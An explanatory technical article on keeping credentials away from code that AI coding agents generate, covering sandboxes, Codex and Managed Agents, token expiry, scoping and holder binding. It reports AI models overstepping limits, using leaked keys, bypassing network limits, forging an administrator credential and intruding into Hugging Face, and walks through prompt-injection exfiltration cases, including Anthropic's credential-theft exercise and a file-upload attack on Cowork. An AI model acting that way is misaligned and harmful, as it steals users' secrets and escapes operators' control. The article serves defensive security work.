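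The agents had found an output that nobody had thought to list, on a website their developers used every day. Most secret scanners read text and would not have detected a key in a screenshot. Company-wide checks would often have missed the repositories, because 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username.

### A prompt that sent out cloud credentials

Exfiltration means moving a secret or other data out of the sandbox to someone who should not have it. Some of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined were written to do this. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. Sixty-eight of the 520 affected skills sent credentials to addresses that attackers controlled. Of the 83 malicious skills, 34 used encoding to disguise what their code did.

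An ordinary agent can also steal a secret if someone gives it the right instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher, playing the attacker, emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like a list of routine setup steps, but one step told Claude to read the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt in Claude Code. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

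Anthropic's defences inside the model missed the attack because they depend on what the user appears to want. They are meant to detect instructions in an email or web page that would turn the agent against its user. Here the user gave the instruction without knowing what it did, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

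Those defences do much better against the attacks they were built for. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. The exercise's 24 out of 25 does not contradict these results, because Anthropic repeated one prompt that had already worked. The figure measures how reliably that prompt worked rather than how often attacks in general succeed, although an attacker needs only one working prompt.

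Asking the user to approve each step would not have helped much either, because the employee in the exercise had already decided to trust the prompt. According to Anthropic, people using Claude Code approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. These are preventing the agent from reading the credential file and blocking the message to the outside address. As long as the finance team's script needs to read the billing key, the team cannot block access to that key and has to rely on network restrictions.

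After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic then added a distinctive string to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What an egress allowlist permits

An egress allowlist is a list of the network destinations a sandbox may contact. It would probably have stopped the theft in Anthropic's exercise, because an attacker's server would not normally be on the list.

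However, the list doesn't control what the script does at an approved host. The invoice script has to reach the repository host, where an attacker can also open an account. Someone who can influence the script could supply a key to their own account and have the script upload the billing key there. A filter that checks only the destination would allow the upload because the host is approved.

Anthropic met this problem in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and gives that code access to a folder the user has chosen. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions,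 read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them through the file storage part of Anthropic's API. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

This attack took files, not credentials, because Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. A key saved in the folder would have been stolen the same way. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities. An operator who approves an address permits every function of the service at that address, for every account that can log in there.

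Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request used. It put a proxy, a program that receives network requests and forwards or blocks them, inside the virtual machine. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token Anthropic gave to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

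A finance team could ask for similar checks on the billing API and the repository host. The repository host would then receive requests only with the team's own key, so the script could not upload anything to a stranger's account. For these checks, the proxy must read traffic that is normally encrypted, and someone must write rules for each service. Few companies will do that for every address on a long list.

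Checking the account also doesn't inspect the content of the request, so the script could still include the billing key in the summary it posts to the team's own repository. An attacker could even have the script misuse the team's access without taking a key.

The filter itself can be faulty. It has to process requests from untrusted code, and if it interprets a request differently from how the network handles it, it may let through something it should block. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, but that the filter it built itself failed. Years of attacks have exposed mistakes in established software, but a company's own filter may not face a serious attack until after release.

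### Keys that nobody handed over

Models have also used keys that nobody gave them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which models used leaked keys and bypassed network limits (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). In a separate case, a model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). If the invoice script commits the billing key to a public repository, another company's agent may be the first to find it.

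## Taking the secret away before generated code runs

Separation in time means removing a secret before generated code starts, so that the code can't leak it. Setup code that a person has written or approved first receives the secret and uses it, for example to download a private package. The operator then removes the secret, but the generated code runs in the same sandbox and may be able to read any copy that setup left there.

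### Codex cloud's two phases

Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a task begins with a container and a copy of the customer's repository. Codex then runs the customer's setup script, which can read the customer's secrets and use the internet to install packages. In the agent phase that follows, the model runs commands in a loop to write and test code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex removes the secrets before this phase starts, and the phase has no internet access unless the customer turns it on.

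Running generated code offline is a useful second precaution in case setup leaves a key behind, but the code could still write that key into the changes it returns.

The settings list "secrets" and "environment variables" separately. Environment variables last for the whole task, so generated code can read them. Secrets are available only to setup scripts, and OpenAI stores them with an extra layer of encryption. If the finance team enters BILLING_KEY as an environment variable, the key stays in the sandbox throughout the agent phase.

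Codex used to keep secrets in the environment for the whole task, according to an OpenAI staff member in *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on the company's developer forum. It now passes them to the setup script through a temporary file and deletes the file when setup ends.

The setup script also runs in its own shell session, so any variable it sets with `export` is lost when that session ends. OpenAI tells customers who want to keep a variable to add it to `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file. This is fine for a harmless setting, but a customer who does it with a secret writes the secret to disk, where the agent can read it.

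### What setup can leave behind

Codex deletes the copy of the secret that it delivered, but the setup script may have made others. Ordinary developer tools make them routinely.

The developer who started the forum thread had a program that depended on packages in private repositories, so the setup script had to log in to GitHub. The script used Git's `insteadOf` setting, which substitutes one web address for another, to put a token into every GitHub address. The developer applied the setting with the `--global` option, which makes Git save it, token included, in `~/.gitconfig`, a file in the home directory. The staff member advised running the Git configuration inside the setup script but did not mention undoing it afterwards. A developer who follows that advice can download the packages, but the token stays in that file, where the agent can find it.

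The script's last line could delete the setting. Git can also read its configuration from environment variables, which would disappear when the setup session ends. But the same developer also wanted to install a signing key, because the company's repositories accept only signed commits. Git signs a commit when it makes one, so if the agent makes the commits, the key has to stay in place while the agent works.

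Package managers leave similar traces. The JavaScript package manager npm saves its login token in `.npmrc`. A setup script can instead write the name of an environment variable there, which npm looks up when it runs. Once the variable is removed, the file can't be used to get the token.

The git integration from E2B, a sandbox provider, removes the token from the repository's address after cloning (copying) the repository. Customers can choose to keep the token there or save a login for later commands, using options named `dangerouslyStoreCredentials` and `dangerouslyAuthenticate`. E2B warns that any process or agent with access to the sandbox can read what they save. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, instead supplies the repository token in a variable named `GH_TOKEN` and configures Git's login with it.

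Caching lets a leftover token outlive the task. Codex saves the container after setup for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares the saved copy. If the setup script leaves a token in `~/.gitconfig`, an agent that later starts from that copy for a colleague has the token too, even if the colleague has no access to the repository that the token unlocks. Codex discards the saved container when someone changes the setup script or the secrets, so replacing a token in the settings removes the copy that contains the old one. The old token still works until someone revokes it at GitHub.

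Customers can also write a maintenance script, which Codex runs when it reuses a saved container. Deleting the token in that script would keep it from the agent, but the saved copy would still contain it. It is better to delete the token in the setup script, which finishes before Codex saves the container.

Separation in time also depends on all setup code being trustworthy. Installing a package can run its author's scripts, which may have access to both the secrets and the internet during setup. The customer's own repository can also define install scripts. If an agent wrote them and nobody read them, generated code runs during setup, which was supposed to exclude it.

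Codex prepares its saved containers from the repository's default branch, the main version of the code, so someone would normally have to merge the agent's change first. This safeguard is weak if people merge changes without reviewing them. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer describes regularly merging Codex's changes and starting the next task before reviewing them.

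### The repository token in Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, also uses a token during setup. The customer supplies a GitHub token when creating a session, and Anthropic uses it to clone the repository into the sandbox. The service still needs the token after setup so that the agent can push (upload) its commits.

Anthropic's engineering article describes wiring the token into the "local git remote", the record of where Git sends changes. If this is meant literally, the token would be in `.git/config`, where generated code could find it. But the article also says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.

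Anthropic's current documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, does not resolve the conflict because it does not say whether code in the sandbox can read the token. It says that the token is for cloning and pushing, that the API does not return it, and that the customer can replace it during a session.

*Managed Agents*, a reference file on a public package-hosting service, appears to be a copy of part of Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, a set of instructions bundled with Claude Code. According to the file, the token never enters the container. Git's requests pass through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox, so code inside "cannot read or exfiltrate it". If so, the protection comes from keeping the token outside the sandbox, and it hardly matters when the generated code runs. But the file's examples use an older Claude model than the current documentation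 does, so the design may have changed.

Outside examinations have not settled the matter either. In April 2026, Pluto Security ran commands inside the sandbox and found that the agent could read environment variables and mounted files but not secrets in the vault. The customer supplies the repository token separately from the vault, and Pluto reports no test of that token. Pluto also found that all outbound traffic went through a proxy that decrypts it, so Anthropic could technically add a token there.

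*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by hi120ki, describes the token as embedded in the Git remote but concludes that the file system contains no tokens. These claims contradict each other if "embedded" means that the token is part of the saved address. The review follows Anthropic's article on this point and reports no inspection of the remote. *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* found a relay for Git traffic inside the virtual machine of a different Anthropic product. This fits the proxy explanation but doesn't show that Managed Agents work the same way.

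It is therefore unclear whether generated code can read the token, though the proxy design seems more likely. A customer could check by mounting a private repository with a disposable token and having the agent search every readable file and variable for the token's exact text. Checking only the remote's address would miss a saved login. Until someone has run this test, it is safer to assume the sandbox can read the token.

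### Filtering what a command inherits

Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer, has no separate setup phase after which secrets could be removed. The developer's shell may already contain several keys when the agent starts. The `shell_environment_policy` setting, described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, controls which of them each command receives. The setting includes the filter for variable names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, which Codex did not apply to its shell snapshots.

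Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* describes the fixed order in which the policy applies its rules. Codex starts with all the developer's variables, a small core set, or none. It can then apply the name filter and drop any variables that match the developer's own patterns. If the developer has listed variables to keep, Codex drops everything else. Last, it adds any variables the developer has defined specifically for the agent's commands.

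Sources disagree on whether the KEY, SECRET and TOKEN filter is on by default. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, which presents its values as the program's actual defaults, passes on the whole environment and skips the filter. Vaughan and *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* both describe the filter as on. The default may vary by version, so a developer who relies on the filter should turn it on explicitly by setting `ignore_default_excludes` to false.

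A variable's name also doesn't reliably show whether it holds a secret. The filter lets through PGPASSWORD, which holds a database password, and DATABASE_URL, which often includes one. It would remove TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM, an on-off setting for a text-processing library that contains no secret. It also removes tokens that a command needs. Vaughan describes tools failing with a vague, unexplained login error because Codex had dropped GITHUB_TOKEN.

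Listing the variables to keep is safer than listing those to remove, because forgetting one causes an error instead of a leak. However, Vaughan warns that Codex treats an empty list of variables to keep as no filter and lets every variable through.

Even a perfect filter controls only what a command inherits. The command may still find the key through /proc or in a saved shell snapshot. It can also open a login shell, which runs the developer's startup files and may reload the key. Codex can forbid login shells through a separate setting, `allow_login_shell`.

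### What the invoice script loses

Suppose the finance team moves its Monday task to Codex cloud and stores BILLING_KEY as a secret. The setup script installs the packages. The agent then writes the invoice script, which looks up BILLING_KEY and finds nothing. Turning on internet access would let the script reach the billing API, but the API would reject the request because it lacks the key.

Posting the summary is easier because the sandbox does not need a repository key. The agent can save the summary as a file among its changes, and the team can then have Codex open a pull request with the access they have already given its GitHub app.

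The team could also move the billing request into setup. A short program that someone has reviewed would use the key to download last week's invoices and save them to a file, and the generated script would add them up offline. A malicious invoice description could still distort the summary, but the script would have no billing key to steal.

This works only if someone knows in advance which data the task needs. An agent that discovers halfway through that it needs a customer's payment history can't fetch it. An agent developing software that calls the billing API also can't test the calls. A cached container would still hold the invoices from the last time setup ran, up to 12 hours earlier, and everyone who shares the container could have an agent read them.

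Developers who need a key during the agent phase can get around the restriction by putting the key in the environment. The developer who started the thread on persistent secrets had a Python program that called several language models and needed its API keys whenever it ran. The developer considered using ordinary environment variables, but wondered what the secrets list was for in that case. The setup script could also copy the secrets into the environment, which would expose them just as much and take more work. Running a separate key-management system seemed too complicated.

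Someone replied that it was better to keep tests that call outside services out of Codex and run them on one's own computer afterwards. The first developer called this "a very sane approach" but was disappointed that Codex could not run the code it was writing.

In the thread, a developer considers the workaround, but we can't tell from one conversation how many people use it. It is tempting because the unprotected list is in the same settings and makes the program work. The developer's last idea was to create API keys just for Codex and discard them when the work was done.

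## What an expiry time limits

Discarding a key after each task works only if someone remembers to do it. A short-lived token, issued for one task or session, stops working by itself after minutes or hours. The service that accepts the token has to enforce this limit. If a billing API issues only permanent keys, a vault can stop releasing a key after an hour, but copies it has already released will still work.

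### How a run gets a short-lived token

The finance team could replace its repository key with a GitHub App, a program that an organisation registers with GitHub and installs on chosen repositories. In GitHub's documented process, the app signs a short statement of its identity with its private key. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token, along with the token's expiry time and the permissions and repositories it covers. The script then sends this token with each request, as it would an ordinary API key, and GitHub checks each time that the token is genuine and has not expired.

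Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials through its Security Token Service (STS). A program asks to take on a role, which is a named set of permissions. It proves its identity with either existing AWS credentials or a signed statement from an outside identity provider that the customer has told AWS to trust.

HashiCorp's Vault can create database credentials on request. It sets up a database account with a random username and password, gives them to the program, and deletes the account when the lease, or period of validity, ends. Expiry therefore depends on Vault being able to reach the database at that moment. HashiCorp's *Vault configuration parameters* describes an option to clear away leases that Vault has failed to end, and warns that this can orphan outside resources. An orphaned database account could keep working, and Vault would no longer try to delete it.

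The three issuers allow very different lifetimes:

| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS STS credentials for a role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Vault database credential | Set by the operator | 32 days | 32 days, unless the operator raises the limit |

According to AWS's *AssumeRole* page, a program that uses one AWS role to assume another gets credentials that last at most an hour. Two other STS calls can give an ordinary user credentials that last 12 hours by default and 36 at most.

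Vault's credentials last 32 days by default, which is surprisingly long for a feature that people adopt to get short-lived credentials. A team that never changes this setting gets credentials that last far too long for a script that runs for a few minutes. In HashiCorp's *Tune the lease time-to-live (TTL)*, an operator asks for a database credential lasting 120 days and Vault cuts it to 32, because that is also the default maximum. A sample database role in HashiCorp's documentation sets more sensible limits, with a default of one hour and a maximum of 24.

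### Expiry, revocation and rotation

Expiry ends a credential at a time the issuer set in advance. Revocation ends it earlier, at someone's request. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, but the old one keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

Permanent keys work until someone revokes them, which people often fail to do. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs that had leaked in public and found that 9,308 still worked. Truffle Security (2026) explains that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment that costs its owner nothing, so nobody replaces it. An expiry time would have disabled these keys without their owners having to act.

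MIND, another security vendor, concludes more broadly from the same data that owners hardly ever rotate their keys. Where the researchers could list a user's keys, only 13.7% of the leaked keys had a newer key alongside them. This is weak evidence for MIND's conclusion, because the researchers needed a working leaked key to look up the others, so the count excludes owners who had replaced a leaked key and deleted it. The figure does show that some owners created a new key and left the leaked one working.

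How easily an issuer can revoke a token depends partly on the token's format. GitHub's older installation tokens are short random strings that a server has to look up in GitHub's records, so deleting the record is enough to revoke the token. In April 2026, GitHub began moving to self-contained tokens of about 520 characters, which it signs and which include details of the app and the installation (GitHub, 2026). A server can check the signature and expiry time without a central lookup, which makes the system faster and more reliable under heavy load.

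The same design makes it hard to revoke a token early. A stolen copy's signature remains valid even after the issuer cancels the token. To reject it before it expires, each server has to check a list of cancelled tokens, which brings back the lookup that the format was meant to avoid. Many issuers instead keep the lifetime short and accept that a stolen token will work until it expires.

GitHub's API has included a way to revoke installation tokens since 2020 (GitHub, 2020). The April announcement does not explain how revocation works with the new format, so a team that plans to rely on it should revoke a test token and then try to use it. The announcement does warn that software looking for the old 40-character format may not recognise the new tokens, so a secret scanner that uses the old pattern could miss one in the invoice script's output.

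According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke STS credentials after AWS has issued them, but AWS checks their permissions on every request, so a customer can make them useless by changing those permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives a rule that denies everything to credentials created before a chosen time. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* notes that the change can take a few minutes to apply. The rule also cuts off legitimate programs that were using the role, and it does not stop a thief who can request new credentials, because those created after the chosen time still work.

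*RFC 7009*, the IETF standard for revoking OAuth tokens, similarly recommends but does not require that issuers be able to revoke access tokens. They must be able to revoke refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. That would help a team that knows an account is compromised but not which tokens the thief has. A server that checks only signatures and expiry times would still accept the revoked tokens until they expire.

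### The exposure window

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until someone notices the theft and revokes the token, whichever comes first:

exposure window = the smaller of (remaining life) and (time to detect and revoke)

Both times start when the token leaks. If the issuer cannot revoke the token early, only the remaining life counts.

| Leaked credential | Remaining life | Time to detect and revoke | Exposure window |
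|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent billing key | Unlimited | 12 months | 12 months |
| Vault credential on its first day | 32 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| One-hour token, 20 minutes old | 40 minutes | 3 days | 40 minutes |
| One-hour token, 20 minutes old, with automatic detection | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 12 months in the table is the average time that working credentials stayed on public pages, which *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced using nine archived snapshots of the web. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. The average only roughly approximates the time to detect and revoke a leaked key, because an owner can delete a key from a page without revoking it. The other times in the table are illustrative.

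Shortening a token's life helps most when detection is slow. If the finance team would notice a leak only in the next Monday's summary, replacing a permanent key with a one-hour token cuts the time an attacker can use it from up to a week to at most an hour. If an automatic system revokes leaked tokens within five minutes, shortening their life from 60 minutes to 15 makes little difference.

An AI agent can still do a lot with a token that expires in an hour. In July 2026 an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, in a summary that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes in full. That averages about 2.7 actions a minute over roughly four and a half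 days. At that rate, a thief could take about 163 actions with a 60-minute token and about 41 with a 15-minute one.

Those numbers are probably low for a busy hour, because the total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover and the average doesn't show bursts. One action can also be a whole script. If the billing API returns 100 invoices per request, a short loop could download thousands in a single action. A shorter lifetime therefore hinders an intruder who has to explore an unfamiliar system more than it hinders one who already knows which request to send.

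### How soon thieves use a key

Attackers who search for keys automatically can act well within 15 minutes. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub as bait and was alerted within minutes that someone was trying them. Almost all the attempts came from one company, so some of the fastest testers may be security firms. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a similar experiment with working AWS keys, and the first unauthorised attempt also came within minutes.

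Automated attackers can be faster still once they have a key. longform.social reports six cases from May 2026 in which they tested AWS keys between 30 and 105 seconds after collecting them from AI infrastructure. These times exclude how long the keys had been exposed before they were collected. Deleting a sandbox does not cancel a key that has already left it, and the attackers went on trying these keys for at least 17 hours after the machine that had exposed them was gone.

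A quick test can lead to serious damage. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that on 28 November 2025 an intruder found credentials in a public storage area and gained full administrative control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes. That is about half the shortest lifetime AWS allows for temporary credentials, so a new one with the same permissions would not have expired in time to prevent the takeover.

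Expiry works much better against leaks that someone finds later. If the invoice script prints a one-hour token on Monday, the token in the session log no longer works by Tuesday. Many leaks in logs, old commits and cached containers are of this kind. The years-old secrets that GitGuardian found still working would have expired long ago if they had been one-hour tokens.

### What outlasts the token

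After the token expires, a thief still has any invoices they copied. They may also have used the token to create another form of access that does not expire.

AWS restricts the use of some temporary credentials to create permanent ones. Credentials from the STS call GetFederationToken cannot manage users and keys through the API. Those from GetSessionToken can do so only if the requester also passed a second login check, such as a code from a device. Credentials for a role have no such general restriction, so if the role has permission to manage users, a thief with a 15-minute credential can create a new user with a permanent key.

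The same can happen in the team's repository. A token with administrative permission could add a deploy key, which gives access to one repository and has no expiry date. Even a token that can only write files could change a program that the team later runs with its own, more powerful credentials. After a leak, the team therefore has to check for new users, new keys and code changes, even if the original token expired days ago.

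### Programs that can request another token

Short-lived credentials can expire partway through a long task. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of tighter security and warns that teams will be tempted to loosen such controls until the agent works again. The usual solution is to let the software renew its credentials or request new ones.

In Vault, a program can extend a credential's lease before it ends, as HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* describes. With HashiCorp's sample settings, a script could keep renewing its database credential but would lose it after 24 hours. If the script also has a Vault token that lets it request database credentials, it can get a new one when the first expires. By default, that token can last up to 32 days.

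GitHub's software libraries use the app's private key to request a new installation token whenever the old one expires. If the invoice script uses such a library inside the sandbox, generated code can read the private key and use it to request tokens for as long as the key remains valid. The one-hour limit on each token then gives very little protection. It is safer for the harness to keep the private key outside the sandbox and give the script one token at a time.

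If a program can request fresh tokens but cannot copy the means of requesting them, access can last no longer than the time left in the run plus the full life of one token. For example, a script in a sandbox that closes after 20 minutes could request a 60-minute token just before the end and send it out, giving an outsider up to 80 minutes of access in total. If the sandbox stays open for days, the script has access for days, however short each token's life is.

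Cloud metadata services make this a practical problem. A metadata service is an address where programs running on a cloud provider's machine can look up facts about the machine and collect temporary credentials for its role. TrustedSec's *So… You Found AWS Access Keys (Part 1)* lists three such addresses on AWS, one for virtual machines and two for different kinds of container. Because the addresses are fixed, generated code can get credentials through an ordinary web request, without searching for a key, and can request new ones when they expire.

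On virtual machines, the newer version of the service requires a program to fetch a session token first. This helps when an attacker can only trick another program into fetching a web address, but TrustedSec points out that code already running on the machine can make both requests. Docker advises blocking metadata addresses that a task does not need. The invoice script needs none of them, since both of its services are elsewhere.

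With workload identity, the platform that runs a program gives it a signed statement identifying it, for example as the finance team's invoice job. The program exchanges this statement for short-lived credentials, which on AWS it does by calling AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity. Nobody has to store a permanent key for the job, so images, backups and settings files don't contain one. Docker recommends short-lived identities of this kind, limited to one task.

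However, the statement identifies the sandbox the code runs in, not the code itself. If generated code can read the statement or request a new one, it can make the exchange, and the issuer cannot distinguish it from the approved program. Workload identity therefore protects against theft of a stored key but does not stop a hostile invoice script from using the team's access throughout its run. To prevent that, the harness has to make the exchange outside the sandbox and stop issuing tokens when the task should be over.

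### Old keys in a broker's cache

A credential broker, which adds the real secret to requests outside the sandbox, can also keep using a key after the team has replaced it. Docker's broker can fetch a secret from a password manager or another program on the host, and by default it keeps the result for 55 minutes before fetching it again. If the finance team puts a new billing key in its password manager at 9:00, the broker may keep sending the old one until 9:55. Revoking the old key at the billing API disables it immediately, but the invoice script may then fail until the broker fetches the new key.

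The cache can also outlast a short-lived token. If the broker fetches a one-hour token that is already 20 minutes old, the token will expire 15 minutes before the cache does. Docker's customers can shorten the cache period or set `--refresh on-demand`, which makes the broker fetch the secret every time it needs it. E2B's broker looks up the current value for each request, so a replacement secret takes effect on the next request.

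## Narrow permissions and tokens tied to one holder

An expiry time limits only how long a token works. An issuer can also limit what the token permits, which service accepts it and who can use it.

| Limit | Question it answers | For the billing token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What may the sender do? | Read invoices, but not change them or issue refunds |
| Audience | At which service? | Only at the billing API |
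| Holder binding | Who may use the token? | Only a sender that proves it has a particular private key |

Audience matters because a program has to send its token to every service it calls. If the invoice script sent the same token to the billing API and the repository host, an attacker who broke into the repository host could use it to read the invoices. With an audience limit, the billing API rejects any token meant for the repository host.

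### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Suppose Dana, who works on the finance team, can read and change invoices, but the invoice agent only needs to read them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (the standard RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another with fewer permissions through an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The agent could exchange Dana's token for one that only allows it to read invoices.

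1. Dana logs in, and the company's login service issues a subject token, which identifies the person the agent will act for. The token consists of labelled fields called claims. Leaving out the times, they might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "token-server",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.write",
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience and `sub` the subject. The `may_act` claim authorises the invoice agent to act for Dana.

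2. The harness has an actor token, which identifies the agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "token-server",
  "sub": "invoice-agent"
}
```

3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a token that can only read invoices at the billing API.

4. The server checks that both tokens are valid, that `may_act` matches the agent, and that company policy allows the request.

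5. The server issues a new token:

```json
{
  "iss": "token-server",
  "aud": "billing-api",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

6. The harness gives this token to the script. The billing API checks the issuer's signature, the audience and the scope, and refuses any attempt to change an invoice, even though Dana could change it.

The `act` claim lets the billing API record that the agent acted for Dana. If the harness sends only Dana's token, the new token has no `act` claim and the billing API cannot tell the agent from Dana. Jones and colleagues call the first case delegation and the second impersonation.

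The script needs a separate token for the repository, because a token valid at several services carries all its scopes at each one. If both services had a scope called `write`, a single token meant for posting the summary would also let the script change invoices.

The exchange does not cancel Dana's original token, so the harness has to keep that token out of the sandbox. Revoking the original later does not automatically revoke the new token. The new token is usually a bearer credential.

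An agent that passes part of its work to another agent can repeat the exchange, and the new token lists the first agent inside the second agent's `act` claim. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that OAuth handles one such handover well but lacks a way to manage longer chains, in which each step should narrow the permissions. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to record agents across token formats.

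All this works only if the billing API accepts tokens from the company's authorization server, and many services for agents do not use OAuth at all. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, which connect agents to tools. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

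With token exchange, the harness has to contact the authorization server whenever it needs a narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server, by adding restrictions called caveats. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues presented the design in *Macaroons* (2014).

It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a message and a secret key into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. Each code in a macaroon serves as the key for the next:

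```text
code 1 = HMAC(root key, token ID)
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "action = read")
code 3 = HMAC(code 2, "invoice date = 30 November to 6 December")
```

The billing company keeps the root key and gives the harness the token ID and code 1. The harness adds the two caveats and gives the script the ID, the caveats and code 3. When the script sends these to the billing API, the API recalculates the chain from the root key. If the result matches code 3, the API checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

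The script can add another caveat, which only narrows the token further. It cannot remove one, because that requires code 1 or code 2, and it cannot compute either from code 3. The harness must therefore keep codes 1 and 2 out of the sandbox.

The finance team's restricted billing key can read every invoice the company has issued. The date caveat would solve this problem, but only if the billing API supported caveats about invoice dates. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a fraud check has approved the request.

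A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy within its caveats. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that checking a macaroon requires the root key, so any server that can check one can also forge one. A newer format called Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures, which a server can check without being able to create them.

Prakash built an identity system for agents on Biscuit, and it rejected all 600 attacks in his tests. Checking a token took less than a millisecond even after five handovers, so speed is unlikely to limit the format's use. Adoption is harder, and Madden's slide presentation *Macaroons* (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

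### What a holder-bound token proves

A holder-bound token works only if the sender proves that it also has a particular private key. The private key creates signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published as RFC 9449 by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes one way to provide this proof.

The program creates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The authorization server then links the token to the public key, often by including a fingerprint of the key in the token. For every later request, the program signs a new proof and sends it with the token. The table shows what the program signs and what the billing API checks.

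| Part of the proof | Check by the billing API |
|---|---|
| Type of request, such as GET to read or POST to send | It matches the request |
| Web address, without any query after a question mark | It matches the request |
| Time of signing | It is recent, preferably within seconds or minutes |
| Unique ID | The API has not seen it before, if the API keeps track of IDs |
| Fingerprint of the token | It matches the token in the request |
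| Nonce, a value chosen by the API, if it uses one | The API issued it recently |

The API also checks the signature and confirms that the public key is the one linked to the token. If the invoice script prints its token in a log, a thief who copies it cannot sign a proof, so the API rejects the token.

A thief who captures both the token and a proof can use the proof only for the same type of request to the same address, and only for a short time. If the API tracks proof IDs, it also rejects a proof it has already received.

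The proof does not cover the query or the body of the request. In many APIs the query selects which records to return, so a proof for reading last week's invoices would also be valid for reading all of them, and a proof for posting the summary would be valid whatever the summary contained. HTTPS, the encrypted connection that DPoP requires, stops outsiders from changing a request in transit, but the script itself can still send a different one.

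Fett and colleagues say audience limits have proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they offer DPoP partly as a simpler defence against a dishonest service that reuses a token elsewhere. A DPoP token still needs a narrow scope, because its legitimate holder can do everything it permits.

The other main method uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection starts. In mutual TLS, the program also presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie a token to that certificate. The authorization server records a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, and the billing API checks it against the certificate used for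 the connection. The API must refuse the request if they don't match.

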